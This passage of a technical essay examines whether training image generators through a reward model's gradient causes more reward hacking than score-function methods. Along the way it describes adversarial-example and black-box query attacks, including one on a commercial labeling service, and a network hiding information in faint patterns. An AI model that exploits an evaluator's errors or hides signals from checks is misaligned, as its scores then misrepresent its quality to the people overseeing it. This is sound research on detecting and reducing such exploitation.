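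Liang and colleagues use this critic's values for PPO and don't train the generator on the critic's gradient. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method scored 0.976 on GenEval, compared with 0.962 for GRPO with the same number of images, while DDPO diverged. When they trained on three rewards at once, their method led GRPO by much more on GenEval (0.924 to 0.771) but scored lower on human preference (0.313 to 0.339).

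Liang and colleagues use the critic's gradient only after training. While the trained generator makes an image, they can push each noisy latent in the direction that raises the critic's prediction, which further improved the results. Euphonium, a video method that Liu, He and Li describe, does something similar during training. It uses the gradient of a reward model for intermediate steps to steer the sampler toward better videos, then updates the weights with GRPO. Training converged 1.66 times faster.

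## Is following a learned evaluator's gradient the same as making an adversarial example?

Reward backpropagation calculates how changing each pixel of an image would change a reward model's score. People who make adversarial examples calculate the same kind of gradient, and Kim and Sim treat reward hacking in image generators as a form of adversarial attack. But an attacker uses the gradient to change the image itself, while reward backpropagation uses it to change the weights of the network that makes the images.

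### The two calculations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step attack on image classifiers. It finds the gradient of the classifier's loss L, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

new x = x + ε × sign(∇x L(x))

On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, this made one network mislabel 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6%.

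For an evaluator's score f, a policy's output a and a step size η, a pathwise update is

new θ = θ + η × ∇θ a × ∇a f(a)

The new weights change the output for the same input by approximately

η × (∇θ a)ᵀ ∇θ a × ∇a f(a)

Without the matrix (∇θ a)ᵀ ∇θ a, this would be an ordinary gradient attack on the output. The matrix describes which changes to the output the weights can make, and how easily. The one-joint arm has a single weight, and its torque rises by 2 per unit of θ, so the matrix is the number 2² = 4. A score slope of 4 therefore moves the torque by 16η.

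If the steps are small enough, an adversarial attack raises the classifier's loss and a pathwise policy update raises the evaluator's score. Neither calculation uses the true reward, so the policy update improves the output only if the evaluator's gradient, backpropagated through the policy, changes the weights in a direction that also raises the true reward.

### One set of weights for every output

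A policy uses the same weights for every input, so evaluator errors that vary from one input to another can cancel, whereas an attacker can calculate a separate perturbation for each image. Suppose a policy can learn only one correction, which it adds to every output. The true slope is 1 for every prompt, but the evaluator's error adds or subtracts 10 at random. An attack on one output would mostly follow the error. The policy follows the average slope, and over 10,000 prompts the error in that average is typically about 0.1. But an error of +10 on every prompt would not cancel, and a larger network could learn different corrections for different prompts.

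In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to alter images of digits so that a frozen classifier would mislabel them as a chosen target digit, using one network per target. The gradient passed through the classifier into the network's weights, as in pathwise training on a frozen reward model, and a second loss penalized differences from the original image. The most successful design fooled the classifier on 95.9% of the images it had to change when the penalty was weak, and on 69.1% when the penalty was ten times as strong. On this simple task, sharing one network's weights across images gave little protection against adversarial examples.

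The networks often darkened patches of light strokes in the digits, without adding the scattered noisy pixels common in earlier attacks. But the changes mainly exploited one classifier's errors. In one test, the altered images fooled the classifier used in training 82.5% of the time, but four other classifiers only 8% to 29% of the time. One of those four had the same design as the classifier used in training and differed only in its starting weights.

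### A mouse that a classifier labels as a cat

Attackers usually limit how much each pixel can change. Training an image generator instead starts from a pre-trained model that produces realistic images, and often penalizes moving away from that model. The pixel limit allows faint noise, even though the resulting image may be very unlikely under the pre-trained model. It rules out a realistic picture of a different animal, which differs from the original in nearly every pixel but may be quite likely under that model.

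DRaFT uses weight decay, which shrinks the adapter's weights toward zero and so moves the generator back toward the pre-trained model. *GARDO* (2025) reports that KL penalties can prevent the most obvious reward hacking but often slow training and hinder exploration.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* also tested whether DRaFT could fool a classifier. Clark and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a mouse, a dog or a bear and rewarded it when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave a high probability to "cat". In the example images, the animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's reliance on texture, which earlier research had found. The generator exploited an error in the classifier, but it did so through visible changes to the image rather than hidden pixel noise.

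The reward did not penalize visible changes, so training did not push the generator to hide them. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system with such a penalty. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded accurate reconstructions and penalized maps that did not look real. A realistic map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, but the first network learned to encode the missing details in a faint, high-frequency pattern. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction even though that part of the map looked solid gray.

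Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, or saving the map as a JPEG, ruined the reconstruction. The first network had learned this code partly from gradients that passed through the second network, much as a generator learns from gradients through a reward model. Pathwise training can therefore produce nearly invisible signals as well as visible exploits, and penalizing unrealistic images does not necessarily prevent them.

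### Does noise in the output help?

Noise in a policy's output can smooth away narrow errors in the evaluator, as in the earlier ripple example. Noise doesn't help if the evaluator's score is nearly linear along an adversarial direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it usually is, and that adversarial examples work because many tiny changes add up when an input has many dimensions. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. If the weights are equal in size, moving each pixel up or down by ε at random typically changes the score by only about εm√n. A 299-by-299 color image has 268,203 values, so the coordinated change has about 518 times the effect. Random noise almost never resembles the adversarial perturbation, and averaging over the noise leaves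 a linear score's slope unchanged.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this explanation with the finding that networks were less linear along the direction of the one-step attack than along random directions. If a reward model's score bends sharply over distances smaller than the noise used for smoothing, smoothing could remove part of the adversarial gradient.

Kim and Sim found some evidence that sharp bends matter. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2, they measured how far the score dropped after a small change to the image against the gradient. When the drop was larger, the images tended to score lower on two other preference models, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). But they took these measurements over the course of training, so other things that changed in that time could also explain the correlations.

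Some pathwise methods get little of this smoothing. DDPG's actor update uses no noise, and DRaFT with the DDIM sampler uses only the starting noise. Different starting noise usually produces a different image, so training averages the gradient over many images but not over small variations of each one.

### Does retraining the evaluator help?

Attackers usually target a fixed classifier, which is more like a frozen reward model than a critic that keeps learning. Retraining can help if the new data includes correct answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues kept generating adversarial examples during training and gave their digit classifier the correct labels, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. New experience can correct a critic in a similar way.

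The map experiment shows that retraining can also make the problem worse. The second network kept training alongside the first, but both were trained for accurate reconstruction, so the second was never penalized for responding to the hidden pattern. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to find changes to a map, too small to see, that would make the second network produce any photograph they chose. As training continued, even smaller changes were enough.

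### Finding adversarial inputs without the gradient

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* suggests that direct access to a reward model's gradient makes reward hacking more likely. Score-function training never computes this gradient, but that doesn't reliably protect it from adversarial directions, because attacks can find adversarial examples using only a classifier's outputs.

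Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They added random Gaussian noise δ to an image x many times and recorded the probability F that the classifier gave to a chosen wrong label. They then estimated the gradient as

(1/σn) × Σᵢ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

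This is the score-function estimator for a Gaussian policy whose mean output is the image, derived with the same log-derivative trick. The attack repeatedly moves each pixel according to the sign of the estimate, changing no pixel by more than 0.05 in total.

| What the attacker learns from each query | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
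| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is especially relevant because the top label is a step function of the image, so a pathwise attack would get no signal from it. Ilyas and colleagues instead measured how well the target label survived small random changes to the image, which gave them a smooth score in place of the step. They also attacked Google's commercial image-labeling service, which then labeled a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%.

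These attacks work because even a poor gradient estimate can be enough to fool a classifier. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

The estimates in the repeated attack are much less accurate than that. Each one uses 50 noise samples for 268,203 pixel values, so by the earlier formula its cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.01. But the true gradient changes slowly, and the noise in successive estimates is independent, so progress along the gradient accumulates while much of the noise cancels. *Prior Convictions* measured a typical cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps. If the gradient did not change, combining the estimates from all 11,550 queries in the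 median attack would give a cosine of about 0.15 with the true gradient.

The main drawback of estimating the gradient is the number of queries, whereas a few steps are often enough with the exact gradient. On an easier task, where any wrong label counted as success, the same estimator failed on 22.2% of images within a limit of 10,000 queries and needed 1,735 queries on average for the rest. *Prior Convictions* reduced these figures to 4.6% and 1,117 queries by using the similarity between neighboring pixels' gradients and between gradients at successive steps.

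These results show that score-function methods can find adversarial inputs, but not that they usually do so when used to train a policy. The targeted attack used thousands of queries on each image and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001, which smooths the classifier very little. In the earlier comparison with DRaFT, DDPO had only about 1,100 images scored per prompt and had to learn one set of weights for all the prompts.

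### Slower progress in the same direction

Where both estimators are valid, they have the same average, so sampling noise doesn't selectively remove the adversarial part of the gradient.

Suppose the evaluator's gradient has a component of 3 in a direction that improves the true reward and a component of 4 in an adversarial direction. The gradient's length is 5, so an exact gradient step of length 1 moves 0.6 in the useful direction and 0.8 in the adversarial one. With the cosine of 0.05 from the earlier 100,000-dimension example, a score-function step of the same length moves on average 0.03 in the useful direction and 0.04 in the adversarial one. Both components are 20 times smaller, but their ratio is unchanged. The rest of the step goes in random directions.

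After the same number of updates, the policy trained with score-function gradients may therefore have exploited the evaluator less only because it has made less progress. It would be fairer to compare the policies when both have reached the same evaluator score. Clark and colleagues see the faster method's speed as an advantage, because finding a reward's flaws quickly helps people fix them.

### When the direction can differ

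This argument doesn't cover training that deliberately cuts off part of the gradient. DRaFT-1's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the full gradient, while DDPO's estimator includes every denoising step. The two methods follow different directions even on average, so we can't use the equality of the estimators to predict which will exploit the reward model more.

The argument also concerns averages, while a training run uses a limited number of samples. A noisy update might carry a policy past a narrow false peak that a precise update would climb. But a small pathwise batch can miss a steep ramp in the score that score-function training would detect. The noise in each update also moves the policy away from its pre-trained model. If a penalty limits that distance, the noise leaves less room for both useful changes and exploits.

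The optimizer can change the direction too. DRaFT and the score-function method in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* both use AdamW, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose changing one weight improves the true reward and its gradient is 1, while changing another only exploits an error and its gradient is 0.1. With exact, steady gradients, the optimizer moves both weights at the same speed, much as the one-step attack moves every pixel by the same amount. If each gradient estimate instead has noise of size 20, the optimizer divides both by about 20, and the useful weight moves ten times as fast as the other on average.

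In this case, noisy estimates favor the useful change. If the exploit had the larger gradient, the same noise would favor the exploit by ten to one. Score-function training could therefore follow a different mix of useful and adversarial directions than pathwise training does. Whether that makes it safer depends on how large the evaluator's false slopes are compared with its true ones.

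## Do reward gradients exploit a reward model more than score-function training does?

Published comparisons don't show that reward gradients exploit a reward model more than score-function training does when both reach about the same score, although few comparisons control for much else. A large 2024 test favored score-function training, and researchers still cite its explanation that access to a reward model's gradient makes hacking more likely. A 2025 test on a newer image generator found little difference between the two estimators, and people rated the images lower after training with either one.

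### The 2024 comparison

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 in five ways on the same reward model, ImageReward. They used 1.5 million prompts written by real users and trained each version until its score stopped rising, except one that diverged.

Two of the methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, backpropagate through the reward model, while the other three use only its scores. Zhang and colleagues' own method is a score-function method like DDPO, with PPO's clipping. Reward-weighted training generates images with the original model and gives the high-scoring ones more weight. RAFT repeatedly trains the current model on its own highest-scoring images.

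Human raters then compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. The table shows the scores on test prompts and the resulting ranks. None of the methods used the aesthetic score as a reward.

| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | ImageReward score | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
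| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT (diverged) | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| No reward training | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |

ReFL reached by far the highest score on the reward it was trained on, but its images were noisy and over-detailed, and people ranked them fourth. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward model's gradients directly.

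The ranks below first place are only indirect. Raters compared each of the other methods with the score-function method and never with one another.

### What else could explain the result?

The ranking doesn't cleanly separate methods that use the reward model's gradient from those that don't, since RAFT never differentiates the reward model and came last. But this is weak evidence because the RAFT run diverged.

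ReFL may have ranked low because it optimized the score further. It raised the ImageReward score by 1.12, compared with 0.675 for the score-function method, and raising an imperfect score further usually exploits more of its errors. Zhang and colleagues show images from several stages of ReFL's training, but they don't report human ratings for a stage where its score was near 0.845. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of a higher score.

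That explanation doesn't work for DRaFT, which scored slightly lower than the score-function method and was still less popular. This is the closest the study comes to a comparison at equal scores, and it does favor score-function training. But the two runs also differed in several other ways:

- DRaFT's memory needs limited it to 3 images per GPU, while the score-function method used 16. Across the 128 GPUs, that is 384 images against 2,048.
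- DRaFT trained a low-rank adapter on the last denoising step only. The score-function method trained on five randomly chosen steps out of 50.
- The score-function method also trained on real images with the original denoising loss, which helps to keep a generator's output realistic. DRaFT did not.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the denoising loss from their own score-function method, the images became grainier and less realistic after the same number of updates. Score-function training could therefore produce similar artifacts, and some of its apparent resistance to hacking came from the denoising loss. ReFL also had a denoising loss, so the lack of one can't explain its noisy images.

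ReFL trained only on the last ten of its 40 denoising steps, and that choice may matter as well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, tested this using a pathwise method that can also train early steps. They trained three generators with PickScore as the reward: one on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one on the least noisy quarter and one on the full range. Annotators compared the three images for each of 200 prompts and marked the worst one if it was too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. They marked images from the generator trained only on the least noisy quarter, which covers the late steps, significantly more often. All three generators learned from the reward's gradient, so the gradient alone can't account for this difference.

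### A comparison at nearly equal scores

Shen and colleagues also compared the two estimators on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching image generator, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. The score-function method was DanceGRPO, which is closely related to Flow-GRPO. Five annotators rated each model's image for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The table shows how often they gave the top rating, "excellent".

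| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent overall | Excellent realism | GenEval | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 5.3% | 8.2% | 0.678 | – |
| ReFL (pathwise) | 0.298 | 3.1% | 5.5% | 0.656 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV (pathwise) | 0.296 | 4.7% | 8.3% | 0.636 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO (score-function) | 0.297 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.585 | 480 |

The scores after training are almost the same, and DanceGRPO's overall rating falls between the two pathwise methods' ratings. With 2,500 ratings per model, the overall percentages have standard errors of roughly 0.35 to 0.45 points, or more if ratings of the same image tend to agree, so the ratings don't clearly separate DanceGRPO from either pathwise method. All three methods raised the reward model's score but lowered the share of images that people rated excellent.

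Other measures are mixed. DanceGRPO had the largest drop on GenEval's object tests, and its images often looked glossy, with pronounced highlights along edges. But it scored higher than both pathwise methods on ImageReward and on a predictor of aesthetic quality, neither of which it was trained on.

This comparison also has limits. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV and were promoting a competing method. Training raised the HPSv2.1 score by less than 0.01, so the two estimators might still differ under heavier optimization.

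The competing method, SRPO, also uses the reward's gradient. It scores each image twice, once with a desirable word such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one, and trains on the difference between the scores. The share of images rated excellent overall rose to 29.4%, while the ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289. SRPO changes the reward as well as the training method, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. It does show that following a reward model's gradient doesn't have to make images worse.

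### Reward hacking without reward gradients

Hong and colleagues found that reward hacking also occurs under score-function training, so it doesn't require access to the reward model's gradient. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from discrete tokens and so has no differentiable path from the reward back to the weights. They used reinforcement learning, which they distinguish from "gradient-based" methods such as ReFL and DRaFT.

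They trained the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with about a billion parameters, for roughly 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, a model of human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO combined

Each run mainly improved what its own reward measures. Training on HPS made colors more vivid but made the images less faithful to the prompt, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. With every reward, the generator also produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

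To find out why the reward models permitted such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing reward models, at 68% accuracy. A reward model that can't distinguish distorted images from clean ones provides no signal against distortions, whether training uses its scores or its gradients.

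Despite these artifacts, training on any of the four rewards raised the smaller model's realism score on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. A version with about seven billion parameters started at 0.547. Training it on HPS lowered the score to 0.475 and training it on Grounding DINO lowered it to 0.517, while the other two rewards raised it slightly. Hong and colleagues mention Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis but didn't train anything with reward gradients, so their study shows that hacking can happen without reward gradients but not which estimator causes more of it.

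Score-function training can also produce the fine-grained noise that Zhang and colleagues attributed to reward gradients. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that models trained with DanceGRPO learned to add high-frequency textures when the reward was PickScore, and exaggerated highlights when it was HPSv2.1. In a study of 360 samples, people preferred the paper's method to DanceGRPO for image quality 69% of the time, even though the paper's method had slightly lower reward scores.

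*GRPO-Guard* (2025) identifies one cause of over-optimization specific to GRPO. On flow-matching models, the clipping that should limit each update often fails to take effect. Fixing the clipping reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate reward hacking. The paper attributes the remaining reward hacking to the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality.

Preference training can push a generator away from realistic images even without a reward model. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* for FlowDPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images. They treat the images that the pre-trained model can produce as a smooth surface within the much larger space of all possible images. They proved that a small gradient step on any loss moves an output off this surface if any part of the movement is perpendicular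 to it. The result depends on the direction of the change, regardless of how training produced it.

### Collapse onto a single image

Training with DRaFT for too long can make a generator produce nearly the same image for every prompt, partly because an average score does not measure variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that every reward has this effect if nothing else limits the generator, because the generator maximizes its expected score by putting all its probability on the best-scoring image for each prompt.

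The proof doesn't depend on how training estimates the gradient, so it applies equally to score-function training. It also explains why randomly disabling parts of the reward model didn't prevent DRaFT's collapse, since this only creates a different reward with its own best image. A KL penalty does change the optimum. Suppose a prompt has two possible images, scoring 7.0 and 6.9, and the pre-trained model is equally likely to draw either. The optimal generator always draws the higher-scoring image without a penalty, but draws it 73% of the time with a penalty of strength 0.1.

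Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking and conclude that it is inevitable without regularization. Clark and colleagues, who introduced DRaFT, had seen hacking as a sign of faults in the reward. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a generator would collapse even if the reward model judged every image perfectly, whereas adversarial noise earns a high score only because the reward model is wrong.

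The proof describes where unlimited training would end, but not how quickly each estimator gets there or what the images look like along the way. It therefore doesn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis about noisy images, but it does mean DRaFT's collapse is poor evidence for that hypothesis.

### Does noise in the updates help or hurt?

Score-function updates are much noisier than pathwise ones. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that this noise does harm, though one might hope it would keep a generator from finding the reward model's errors. Only a small part of each Flow-GRPO update improves the reward, and the rest moves the generator in random directions. A reward for legible text, for example, doesn't constrain the image's style, so the style can drift. Over many updates, this drift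 accumulates into visible artifacts.

McAllister and colleagues' own method makes the updates less noisy without differentiating the reward model. It generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise and measures the difference between them. It then trains every denoising step to move toward the higher-scoring image, by an amount that depends on the gap in scores. They report that this reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO, and did so faster, with fewer hacking artifacts. If a more precise estimate of the direction that increases reward generally made hacking worse, their method should have produced more artifacts. However, it also changes how training distributes credit among the denoising steps, so less noise may not fully explain the result.

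*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) gives similar evidence from a method that does use the reward's gradient. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method learned faster than methods that don't use that gradient, kept more variety and stayed closer to the original model. But it trains the generator toward a target of the original model plus a correction for the reward, which may have preserved the variety.

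### What would a fair test hold fixed?

A fair test would start both runs from the same generator and use the same prompts, reward model, trainable weights and random noise during sampling. The noise must match because the two estimators have the same average only when they average over the same noise, and pathwise methods usually use a sampler that adds none after the start.

The runs should also train the same denoising steps with the same strength, which is hard to arrange. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ReFL, DRaFT, PPO and GRPO can all be written as estimates of one ideal correction to the generator, with different weights on different steps. Many pathwise methods are badly biased at early steps, where they have to score a rough guess at the finished image. Score-function estimates are unbiased but become noisier at late steps. If each method trains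 mainly on the steps where its estimates are reliable, comparing the two estimators also compares early steps with late ones.

Pathwise methods also differ from one another. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by which image the reward model scores, which steps receive the gradient, how much weight each step gets and how much of the gradient passes between steps. Changing these choices improved results on most of the paper's measures, so a test of DRaFT-LV alone would be weak evidence about reward gradients in general. Wang and colleagues compare their methods mainly with other pathwise ones, so their results don't help settle how pathwise and score-function estimators differ.

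Both runs should use the same penalty for moving away from the original model, but the same setting doesn't guarantee that the two generators stay equally close to it. When Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with DRaFT, SDXL produced good images at a KL penalty setting of 10, while version 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Measuring how far each generator has moved would be safer.

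The comparison should then cover the whole course of training. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* evaluated a checkpoint every five updates and plotted reward against variety for each one. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead trained seven methods until their aesthetic scores were all close to 6.0, then compared them on 12 other measures. One of these, FID, which measures how far a set of images has moved from a reference set, ranged from 49 to 101, so methods with similar trained scores can differ widely in their side effects. None of the seven methods backpropagated through the reward model.

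Researchers would need to compare the runs twice, once at equal scores and once at equal distances from the original model. Random drift moves a score-function run away from that model without raising its score, so it has probably moved further than a pathwise run with the same score, which puts it at a disadvantage. When the runs are matched by distance, the pathwise run has probably reached a higher score and had more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Reporting only one of these comparisons could therefore determine which method appears to exploit the reward model more.

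To compare the two methods, people should judge their images side by side, without knowing which method made which, on prompts that weren't used in training. A second reward model would be a weaker substitute because it may miss the same flaws as the first. In Hong and colleagues' test, several reward models failed to detect the same kinds of artifacts.

A further run could test whether precise updates cause a generator to exploit the reward model's errors. It would follow the reward model's gradient, but with random noise added until its updates varied as much as those of score-function training. If precision is the problem, people should prefer the noisy run's images to those from the run without added noise at the same score, whereas if McAllister and colleagues are right about drift, people should like the noisy run's images less.

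## How does an actor and its critic resemble a generative adversarial network?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator through the gradient of a discriminator, while continuing to train the discriminator on the generator's latest outputs. It resembles an actor and a critic that learn together, although a discriminator and a critic have different objectives. Reward models used to train image generators also provide a gradient, but they usually stay frozen.

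### The two losses of a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. Training the discriminator maximizes

E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

where x is a real image. The first term is high when real images get high probabilities, and the second is high when generated images get low ones. In the simplest version, training the generator minimizes the same expression. This makes a zero-sum game, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, because the two networks' losses always add up to zero. The generator's gradient runs from the discriminator's output through the generated image and into the generator's weights, so this is a pathwise update.

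In the simplest version, the generator minimizes log(1 − D(G(z))) and learns slowly at the start, when the discriminator easily recognizes generated images. If the discriminator's last step converts an internal score h into a probability with a sigmoid, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to h has size D, which is only 0.01 for an image that the discriminator gives a 1% probability of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest maximizing log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.99. For this image, the gradient points the same way but is 99 times as large. The game is then no longer zero-sum, but the two networks' updates still push D(G(z)) in opposite directions.

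For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the image's probability densities under the real data and the generator. For example, it outputs 0.75 for an image three times as likely under the data as under the generator. Once the generator matches the data, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so its gradient is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the discriminator is always the best possible one, the game's only optimum is for the generator to match the data. In practice, they alternated single updates of the two networks. They also warned that training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator can make the generator produce the same output for many different noise inputs. DRaFT's generator collapsed in a similar way when it trained for too long on a frozen reward model.

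### An environment where the critic is a discriminator

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) matches the generator to the actor and the discriminator to the critic. Only the discriminator receives real images and only the critic receives rewards, so the generator has to learn from the discriminator's gradient and the actor from the critic's. The comparison fits DDPG better than PPO, which doesn't train the actor through the critic's gradient.

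To make the match exact, Pfau and Vinyals describe an artificial environment in which an action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either the actor's image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 if it isn't. A critic that predicts this reward from the image is estimating the probability that the image is real, just as a discriminator does. A few adjustments complete the match:

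- The actor must not see the environment's state, or it could simply copy the real image.
- The critic trains on the discriminator's logarithmic loss instead of a squared error, and the gradient it passes to the actor is rescaled to match.
- The actor doesn't update when the environment shows a real image.

The actor can't affect the reward. Half the images are real regardless of what the actor generates, so the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic can still learn that real images tend to have, for example, sharper edges, and predict a higher reward for sharp edges. The actor then sharpens its edges, the average reward stays at ½, and the critic's next updates remove the higher prediction for sharp edges. Any increase in predicted reward that the actor achieves is an error that the critic's training corrects, so the two work against each other.

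Pfau and Vinyals also compared the techniques each field used to stabilize training. In the table, "no" means that nobody had shown the technique to help as of 2016.

| Technique | What it does | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing learning | Pauses a network that gets too far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalization | Rescales a network's internal values across each batch | Yes | Yes |
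| Label smoothing | Replaces targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme ones | Yes | No |
| Historical averaging | Penalizes weights far from their past average | Yes | No |
| Minibatch discrimination | Judges whole batches, to detect a lack of variety | Yes | No |
| Replay buffer | Trains the evaluator on older outputs too | No | Yes |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards varied outputs | No | Yes |
| Compatible critic | Ties the critic's slope to the policy's weights | No | Yes |
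| Target networks | Use slow copies to compute the critic's targets | Not applicable | Yes |

Target networks don't apply to GANs because a discriminator's targets are fixed labels that don't depend on predictions about later states. Pfau and Vinyals tried a replay buffer of old generated images but couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions. One possible reason is that a discriminator trained against old images still gives the generator a nonzero gradient after the generator has matched the data.

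### Prediction and opposition

In an ordinary environment, the actor's choices do affect the reward, and the conflict between actor and critic largely disappears. If an action earns a return of 10 and the critic predicted 8, training raises the prediction. The actor and critic can therefore both reach their best results at the same time. Training a discriminator, by contrast, lowers the scores of generated outputs whenever the discriminator can distinguish them from real ones, however good they are.

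This difference affects what happens to an evaluator's errors. Suppose a generator learns that adding a faint stripe to its images raises the score:

- **Discriminator:** The next batch contains striped images labeled as generated. Real images have no stripes, so training soon makes the stripe lower the score.
- **Critic that keeps learning:** Its prediction falls once the observed returns turn out lower than predicted, although bootstrapping can delay this.
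- **Frozen reward model:** It gets no new labels, so the stripe keeps earning the same bonus.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a formula for this correction when a student language model learns to imitate a teacher. Up to a constant for each prompt, the best discriminator's reward for a response is the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the teacher divided by its probability among the student responses used as negative examples. If the student gives a response ten times as often as the teacher does, its reward is log 10, or about 2.3, lower than that of a response both give equally often.

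*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) directly tested the effect of freezing the discriminator. Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train students to imitate GPT-5-Chat. In one run, they trained a discriminator on a fixed student's responses and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the student was producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were far from the teacher's style. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. Both runs used score-function updates, so the choice of estimator can't explain the difference.

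A discriminator only corrects differences from its reference data, though. It doesn't penalize flaws common in that data, and it may score an excellent output low if the data contains nothing like it. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) also warns that a reward learned this way may extrapolate poorly when the policy drifts far from the expert's examples.

### How the game can go in circles

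Retraining the evaluator can also keep the generator from settling. Suppose the generator outputs a single number x, every real example is 0, and the discriminator scores an output as y times x, so that its slope is y. The generator moves x up this slope. The discriminator changes y to lower the score of x relative to real data, which always scores 0. If both update at the same time with a step size of 0.1,

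new x = x + 0.1y

new y = y − 0.1x

Training starts at x = 1 and y = 0. After 16 steps, x is close to the right answer, 0, but the discriminator's slope has reached −1.08 and pushes x past 0. After 63 steps, x has gone negative and returned to 1.37, further from the answer than at the start. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so the point (x, y) moves in widening circles. If training updates the networks in turn instead, the circles stay about the same size. If training froze the discriminator at step 16, its slope would stay at −1.08 and x would fall without limit.

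Now replace the discriminator with a critic. Let the true reward be −x²/2, which is also best at 0 and has a slope of −x. For simplicity, suppose the critic can observe this slope and moves y toward it:

new y = y − 0.1(x + y)

The only change is the extra −0.1y, which gradually removes the critic's old slope. The critic lags behind the actor, so x still overshoots, but the swings die out. After 63 steps, x and y are both about 0.03. Real critics can still diverge because they learn slopes only indirectly and their training targets depend partly on their own predictions.

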